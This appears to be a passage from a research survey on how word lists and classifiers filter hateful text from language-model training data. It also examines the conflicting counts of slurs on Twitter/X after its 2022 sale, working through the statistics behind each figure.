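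The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail flagged. These are not general error rates, because the researchers chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and when two systems disagree, at least one must be wrong. A representative estimate would weight each pattern of agreement by how often it occurs on the web.

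The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. These figures imply that each wanted to remove about 17% of the sentences, but that they agreed on removing only about 9%. At least one of them objected to about 24%, so removing every sentence that either student objected to would still have kept about three quarters of the sample. More annotators from different backgrounds could change these proportions, especially for sentences about sex work and politics.

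If the 88.5% were roughly right for web text in general, only about 115 of every 1,000 flagged sentences would deserve removal. A quality filter that kept 905 of the 1,000 could have kept all 885 harmless sentences and removed 95 of the 115 harmful ones. The earlier survival rate of 90.5% is therefore compatible with a filter that removes most harmful text or one that removes almost none.

The audit's comparison of identity groups is harder to interpret because it covers only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Among these, Shutterstock's list flagged 76.8% of sentences with transgender mentions and 48.5% of those with cisgender mentions, while Llama Guard flagged 38.1% and 21.5%. Suppose Shutterstock's list flags 20 out of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag 5 different sentences about the first group and 20 about the second. Among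 flagged sentences, Shutterstock's rate is 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, although the list flags 2% of all sentences about each. Shutterstock's list flagged 99.3% of the audit's sentences mentioning Central America and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, probably because many came from one kind of page, such as adult advertising. Flag rates among all sentences about each group would show whether a filter flags some groups more often than others.

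Stranisci and colleagues also report harm that the filters missed, but this finding relies on the guardrails' labels. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, each guardrail labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe labels concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was designed to detect. The guardrails also disagreed with one another. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard's kappa with either was only 0.30 to 0.34. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each agreed more with Shutterstock's word list (kappa 0.50) than with Llama Guard.

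### Using a list to select pages for a second check

A list does less damage if a match only sends a page to a more careful filter. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this design on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The subject is different from hate, but the method works the same way:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on risky topics. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained.
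2. A page with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data without further checks. This applied to 91.6% of pages.
3. A classifier, ModernBERT, reads the other pages and decides which to remove.

The researchers report that the list alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%, depending on the test set. These figures come mostly from scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The list had already matched every ordinary web page in the test set, so it couldn't miss any of them. Its precision on web pages was also much lower. A language model judged that only about 8,500 of about 75,000 matched pages, or 11%, contained the risky knowledge.

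The second stage, a classifier, can correct false positives like these. In the last part of training, which used more scientific text, the list alone would have removed 9.4% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%. Models filtered with the list alone and with both stages throughout scored about the same on a multiple-choice test of risky knowledge, at 35.4% and 35.3%. A model trained on unfiltered data scored 43.0%, and guessing gets 25%. Average scores on general tests were 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the list alone and 57.4% with both stages.

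The classifier still removed some documents by mistake, including a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a question about protecting software from copying. O'Brien and colleagues had set it to remove any document that scored above about 0.01 out of 1, because they preferred false positives to misses. A threshold of 0.5 would have reduced removals to 2.0%, but could have let through more of the dangerous text.

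A second stage that checks only the pages matched by the list cannot catch the harmful pages that the list missed. In the earlier worked example, the list matches 400 of the 1,000 hateful posts and 1,600 harmless ones. Suppose a classifier then checks these 2,000 posts and flags 90% of the hateful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. It removes 360 hateful and 80 harmless posts, so precision rises from 20% to 82%. Recall falls from 40% to 36%, because the classifier misses 40 hateful posts in addition to the 600 that the list missed.

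A broader list makes sense when a classifier then checks the posts it flags. Adding "tourists", which slightly worsened the list as a labelling rule, sends the classifier 500 more posts, 50 of them hateful. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, recall rises to 40.5% and precision falls only to 80%. The main drawback is the computing time for 500 more checks. Broadening the list works only for coded terms that the compilers know, and hateful text has no technical vocabulary as distinctive as virology's.

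A two-stage filter can also work without a word list. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes software for preparing the smaller datasets that developers use after the main training. It accepts a text if Detoxify's highest toxicity score is below 0.1, rejects it if the score is above 0.5, and can send anything in between to a language model. This saves computing time, but texts that Detoxify wrongly scores below 0.1 or above 0.5 never reach the language model. For example, Dorn and colleagues found that Detoxify rated their harmless tweets with reclaimed slurs as highly toxic.

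Even a perfect filter might not produce a model that avoids hateful language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering keeps a model from learning precise knowledge, which appears in few documents, but not from developing general tendencies such as producing toxic text. They cite experiments in which models trained without harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to learn what harmful text looks like to avoid it.

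### Filters in recent open corpora

Several large English corpora built after C4 do not apply its rule of removing any page that contains a word on its blocklist. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes adopting some of C4's rules, such as those on very short pages and placeholder text, but the word list is not among the rules it names. *Dolma* (2024) reports keeping only one of C4's quality rules, which removes paragraphs without closing punctuation. Dolma's makers used a classifier to find toxic text.

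Many developers now filter pages by web address. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, starts by removing adult sites on a blocklist. *Olmo 3* (2025) removed pages with banned words or parts of words in their addresses, about 1% of the collection. In one sample, *FLUX* (2026) removed 12,057 pages with a list of blocked sites and another 3,284 with three word lists applied to addresses, together about 0.3% of the text. One of the word lists matches anywhere in an address, so it is prone to the Scunthorpe problem. Checking addresses keeps medical pages that mention sex, but it misses hateful posts on ordinary forums.

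Word lists remain in use for other languages. *Fietje* (2024), which introduces a Dutch model, removed every document that contained a listed word. Its list includes "zak", which also means "bag", and "pleuritis", an inflammation around the lungs. The paper acknowledges that the list was too strict and mentions plans to add other measures.

In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) still used Shutterstock's list for a German model, but removed a page only if more than 0.5% of its words were on the list. A 1,000-word page can contain five matches and is removed at the sixth. The threshold corrects C4's bias against long pages but creates one against short pages, because a single match removes any page of fewer than 200 words.

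Other developers keep doubtful pages but label or separate them. The Slovak part of FineWeb2 includes flags for matches to a profanity list, and *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reports that it still contains groups of adult spam pages. The makers of a Portuguese corpus described in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) scored every document for toxicity and moved those scoring above 3 to a separate subset. They excluded this subset from training but published it, so other researchers can check what the filter removed.

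## Twitter's 300 slurs: measuring hate on a platform by counting words

Researchers and campaigners also use word lists to track the amount of hate on a whole platform. Such counts were at the centre of a dispute over Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought it on October 27, 2022. Musk had promised fewer restrictions on speech, and most of the remaining staff left within a month. Campaigners and the company both started from a list of slurs, but campaigners reported that hate speech was rising, while the company replied that hardly anyone saw it.

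### Six slurs in one week

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit with offices in the United States and Britain, published an early count in *Fact check* (2022). For each of six slurs, it used the analytics tool Brandwatch to count English-language tweets containing the word in the week beginning October 31, including retweets and quote retweets.

| Group the slur targets | Mentions in the week | Compared with the 2022 average |
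|---|---|---|
| Trans people | 33,926 | Up 53% |
| Black people | 26,228 | Triple |
| Gay men | 21,903 | Up 39% |
| Jews | 2,598 | Up 23% |
| Non-white people | 1,256 | Up 62% |
| Hispanic people | 935 | Up 67% |

Mentions of the six slurs rose by about 73% in total, and the n-word accounts for nearly half of the increase. CCDH counted the spelling ending in "-er", which probably excluded many reclaimed uses. Otherwise it counted every mention, including quotations and complaints. A tweet with 5,000 retweets adds 5,001 to the total, whether it insults someone or condemns an insult.

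CCDH published these numbers to rebut two claims, but the numbers don't quite contradict either. Musk had tweeted that hateful speech fell below prior norms "at times this week", which can be true even if the weekly total is high. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, had said that views of hateful content in Twitter's search results were about 90% below their earlier level. CCDH's numbers can't test that claim because CCDH counted tweets rather than views. Fortune (2022) reported that Roth did acknowledge a recent increase in hateful conduct.

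On November 23, Musk announced that hate speech impressions were "down by 1/3 from pre-spike levels", in a tweet that Gizmodo reproduces. An impression is one showing of a tweet to one user. Musk didn't explain how Twitter had identified the hate speech. NY1 (2022) reported a fall *to* one third of the earlier level, which would be twice as large. It also reported CCDH's response, which counted replies, retweets and likes instead of impressions. For tweets with slurs against Black, gay and trans people, these were 273% higher than in the two weeks before the sale. Like impressions, they don't measure approval, because replies can include objections.

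### 300 slurs, scored for toxicity

In March 2023, Twitter published an analysis by Sprinklr, a software company it had partnered with. Sprinklr searched all public English tweets from January and February for 300 slurs and found about 550,000 tweets with at least one, according to The Hindu. An AI model then scored these tweets for toxicity. Sprinklr counted a tweet as toxic if it used a slur to demean an individual, attack a protected category or dehumanise marginalised groups, according to its description quoted by Social Media Today. About 15% of the tweets met this definition, and Sprinklr attributed most of the rest to uses such as reclaimed speech and casual greetings.

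Twitter commented that "most slur usage is not hate speech" and that it focused on impressions. It also reported that hate speech received 67% fewer impressions per tweet than non-toxic tweets with slurs. Twitter acknowledged that Sprinklr's definition of hate speech was narrower than its own. In an update for April and May, it reported that hate speech made up 0.003% of English-language impressions according to Sprinklr's model and 0.012% according to Twitter's, a fourfold difference.

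The finding that most slurs on Twitter aren't attacks was already about ten years old. Researchers at the British think tank Demos collected 126,975 English tweets over nine days in November 2012 for *Anti-social media* (2014), using terms from Wikipedia's list of ethnic slurs. They judged as many as 70% of the uses non-derogatory, often because people were describing themselves or their own community. About 500 tweets a day looked like abuse of an individual. Demos' headline figure was 10,000 tweets a day containing racial slurs, but "white boy" made up 48.9% of them. Without it, the figure would have been about 5,100.

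### One set of tweets, two headlines

Twitter's and CCDH's figures can both be correct. Suppose a platform has the following weekly numbers before and after a sale.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with a listed slur | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Toxic tweets among them | 150 | 240 |
| Views per toxic tweet | 100 | 60 |
| Views per non-toxic slur tweet | 180 | 180 |
| All views of toxic slur tweets | 15,000 | 14,400 |
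| All views on the platform | 500 million | 500 million |

A campaigner who counts every mention of a slur can report that slurs are up by 60%. The company counts only toxic uses as hate speech and measures current views instead of mentions, so it can report that hate speech makes up only 0.003% of views and gets 67% fewer views per tweet than other uses of slurs.

Twitter's analysis therefore didn't answer CCDH. Both months that Sprinklr examined came after the sale, and without earlier figures to compare them with, its results, including the 67% figure, can't show whether hate speech had risen or fallen. The 67% figure would also stay the same if toxic and non-toxic slur tweets both became ten times as common.

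The 67% gap also doesn't show that Twitter's efforts to limit the reach of hateful tweets were working, since people who post insults may have fewer followers, or post more often in replies that few users read. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Hateful posts in its data received about a quarter as many likes as ordinary posts both before the sale (an average of 2.4 against 9.3) and after it (2.7 against 10.0). Likes are an imperfect substitute for views (the correlation was 0.61 in 2023), but the steady ratio gives no sign that new restrictions made a difference.

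### Does the rise survive a toxicity filter?

Sprinklr's 15% figure raises a fair objection to CCDH's count. If most uses of slurs are harmless, the rise could have come entirely from harmless uses, such as people quoting slurs. To test this, researchers need to apply the same filter to tweets from before and after the sale.

Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, did so for 2022:

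1. They took keywords from an earlier study of hateful Reddit communities and added the 100 most distinctive words from each of 21 more.
2. Three annotators rated each word 0 (not hateful), 1 (sometimes hateful) or 2 (always hateful). Words with a total of at least 4 stayed on the list. After checking how people used these words on Twitter and removing those with a different meaning there, the researchers had 49.
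3. They collected all matching tweets from five random five-minute periods a day.
4. They kept tweets that Perspective scored above 0.7 for toxicity and no higher than 0.3 for sexually explicit content, because many toxic-looking tweets were pornographic.
5. As a baseline, they counted tweets from the same periods that contained the word "thing".

Under the rule in the second step, a word could stay on the list even if one annotator considered it not hateful at all, as long as the other two considered it always hateful. The baseline guards against mistaking a busier platform for a more hateful one. Weekly counts of "thing" also correlated with those of "tell" (0.84) and "any" (0.76).

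Hateful tweets roughly doubled right after the sale, while the baseline stayed steady. The increase appeared with stricter and looser thresholds, and without any filter. This is the best evidence that harmless uses don't explain the rise. The filter makes mistakes, since slurs also raise Perspective's scores, but those mistakes would have to become much more common just after the sale to produce a doubling.

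Hickey and colleagues also followed 195 users who posted hateful tweets in October or November, and found that the hateful share of their tweets quadrupled. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because the researchers picked the users for their hateful tweets. If more such tweets appeared after the sale, more of the users entered the sample because of something they posted then. Their timelines would show a jump at that point even if most of them were usually no more hateful than before.

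The later study extended the count to June 2023 and checked posts by hand. Of 100 random posts containing a listed word, 44 were clearly harmful, compared with 91 of 100 after filtering. Most of the remaining errors were counter-speech, reclaimed words and pornographic posts, often by trans sex workers.

| Weekly average, scaled up from the samples | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
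| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +50% |
| Baseline posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |

Relative to the baseline, hateful posts became about 38% more common. The hate sample contains only about 3,000 posts, or some 40 a week, so averages over months are much more reliable than figures for single weeks. Posts with a transphobic slur increased the most, by 260%, and this figure leaves out the week with the most such posts. The overall rise of 50% includes a large spike in April 2023, when a beer advertisement with a transgender influencer led to a boycott. Without the week with the most hateful posts, the rise was 44%.

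The estimated increase fell from a doubling to 50% partly because Hickey and colleagues had dropped an insult about intelligence from the list, since people mostly used it for general hostility, not against an identity group. Hate speech had also started to rise shortly before the sale, which probably lowered the estimate by raising the baseline. That early rise also makes it harder to blame specific decisions by the new management. Users may have expected looser rules, and the US midterm elections were approaching. The researchers don't claim to have found the cause.

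The paper's figures for likes are less consistent. It puts the growth in likes on baseline posts at 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its weekly totals imply 32%. Its summary reports a doubling of likes on hateful posts, but the measured increase is 70%. Likes still grew faster on hateful posts than on baseline posts, whichever of these figures is used.

### Which words are on the list

Arun, Chhatani and colleagues (2024), in *X-posing Free Speech*, searched for 32 keywords, chosen by severity, relevance and diversity from Wikipedia's list of ethnic slurs. They tried to collect every matching English tweet, excluding retweets, from a month before Twitter's sale to a month after it, and found 1,008,111. The HateXplain classifier labelled 288,566 of these hateful.

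Arun and colleagues report that tweets containing the keywords increased by 32.81%. Their paper also gives daily averages of 15,337 before the sale and 16,658 after it, a rise of only 8.6%. It calls these tweets hateful, but multiplying the averages by the number of days gives almost exactly the million tweets in the full collection, so they must include every match. The larger figure might be an average of the increases for individual keywords, which would give a rare slur as much weight as a common one. Tweets containing "commie", one of the keywords, rose 64.7% in a period that included the midterm elections.

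The studies also disagree about the level of hate, as their daily averages show.

| Count | Words | Retweets | Matching tweets per day | Judged hateful per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, first full week after the sale | 6 | Included | 12,400 | Not judged |
| Arun and colleagues, September–November 2022 | 32 | Excluded | 16,000 | 4,600 |
| Sprinklr, January–February 2023 | 300 | Not stated | 9,300 | 1,400 |
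| Hickey and colleagues, after the sale | 48 | Included | Not given | 460 |

The 300-word list matched fewer tweets per day than the six-word list. Dates and retweets explain some of this, but the choice of words matters more than their number, because a few common terms produce most of the matches. The differences in the last column are harder to explain, because they could come from the words, the classifiers or the data source. The filter Hickey and colleagues used may also discard many harmful posts along with the harmless ones.

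Only people with access to Sprinklr's list can work out how much it contributed to the differences. One user objected that Twitter hadn't published the list, in a note preserved in the Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023). (Birdwatch was the earlier name of the feature that lets Twitter users add corrections to tweets.) Twitter itself had identified the 300 slurs, according to the note.

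The missing list matters because the choice of words can determine the toxic share. Suppose a list matches 10,000 tweets and 44% of them are toxic, the share Hickey and colleagues found in their hand check. Adding one word that matches another 20,000 tweets, 1% of them toxic, lowers the share to 15%. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether Sprinklr's 15% reflects how people use slurs or which words Twitter chose. In Twitter's earlier audit of its own abuse model, the auditors named the words and gave separate figures for them.

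The definition of a slur can also change. Hickey and colleagues point out that X now considers "cisgender" a slur, although it is a standard medical term for people who aren't transgender. If X added the word to a list without saying so, later counts would not be comparable with earlier ones.

### Other counts of the same period

A study of antisemitism on Twitter also combined a word list with automatic judgement. One of its researchers wrote in Fortune (2023) that the team collected over a million tweets containing any of 119 terms, then used a combination of 22 published algorithms to label those that were "plausibly antisemitic". The average number of tweets with this label was 105% higher after the sale than before. The researcher estimated that the system was right about 75% of the time, which implies some 250,000 errors in a million tweets. Since the system labelled only 325,739 tweets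 antisemitic, the actual number is very uncertain.

The increase is more reliable only if the errors stayed about as common, and they may not have. Ye, the rapper formerly known as Kanye West, was in the news that autumn for antisemitic remarks, and people who condemned the remarks would have used some of the 119 terms.

Deleted tweets also distort the comparison, because the team collected its earlier tweets in December, after Twitter or the users had removed some of them. Older tweets had more time to be deleted, which makes the past look less hateful than it was. Tonneau and colleagues found that 20.4% of hateful tweets from one day in September 2022 were gone five months later. If a fifth of the older hateful tweets had disappeared and none of the recent ones, a constant amount of hate would look like a 25% rise. That isn't enough to explain a doubling, but it could matter for smaller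 increases.

An analysis published in UnHerd found no sustained increase in slur frequency after Twitter's sale, and suggested that this might be partly because the company removed trolls who had been testing the new limits. Slur frequency did rise moderately from the start of February 2023, largely because of a vulgar word for the female genitals. People use that word against all sorts of targets, so its effect on the total is weak evidence of hatred towards any particular group. The longer study by Hickey and colleagues found that the rise after the sale lasted until at least May 2023, and it is stronger evidence because it used a toxicity filter and a baseline.

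### Hate that no slur count can see

All of these counts miss hateful tweets without a listed word, so Twitter's statement about the reach of "hate speech" covered only tweets with slurs. From their labelled random tweets, Tonneau and colleagues estimate that users of eight languages posted about 225,000 hateful tweets on a single day before the sale, not counting retweets. Even if only a tenth of those tweets were in English, that tenth would be 16 times the daily number of toxic tweets implied by Sprinklr's figures. The definitions and dates differ, but a gap this large suggests that Sprinklr's analysis left out most hate speech on Twitter.

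The counts also leave out images. On December 2, 2022, Twitter suspended Ye for posting a Star of David with a swastika inside it. A search for slurs would not have found that post. Sprinklr's analysis did not cover hateful images or symbols. Most of these studies covered only English, the language of about 31% of posts on the platform, according to Hickey and colleagues.

These omissions affect a trend only if the hate that researchers miss changes differently from the hate they count. If moderators start deleting fewer slurs, for example, people who used to write in code may switch to open slurs. A slur count would then rise even if total hate stayed the same. Stricter moderation could have the opposite effect and make a platform look less hateful than it is. Hickey and colleagues leave the balance between open and coded hate on X to future work.

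### Measuring X after 2023

Outside researchers have found it much harder to repeat these studies since X restricted access to its data. Hickey and colleagues lost access during their project and had to cut their baseline sample from 25 minutes of posts a day to five. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, published in October 2026, still relies on tweets from 2022 and 2023. Its comparison group is better than a search for "thing", though. It consists of 2,186,054 German-language tweets from the Internet Archive's copy of a stream that used to provide a random 1% of all public tweets.

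In July 2023, responding to a Bloomberg article about harmful content, Twitter again rejected the claim of a rise. It strongly disagreed that such content was increasing and said that 99.99% of tweet impressions were of healthy content (Fortune, 2023). It credited a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which it shows problematic tweets to fewer people instead of deleting them. Outsiders can't easily tell which tweets Twitter has restricted. To check the 99.99% figure, they would need a random sample of impressions, with the text and images that users saw, and people to label it.
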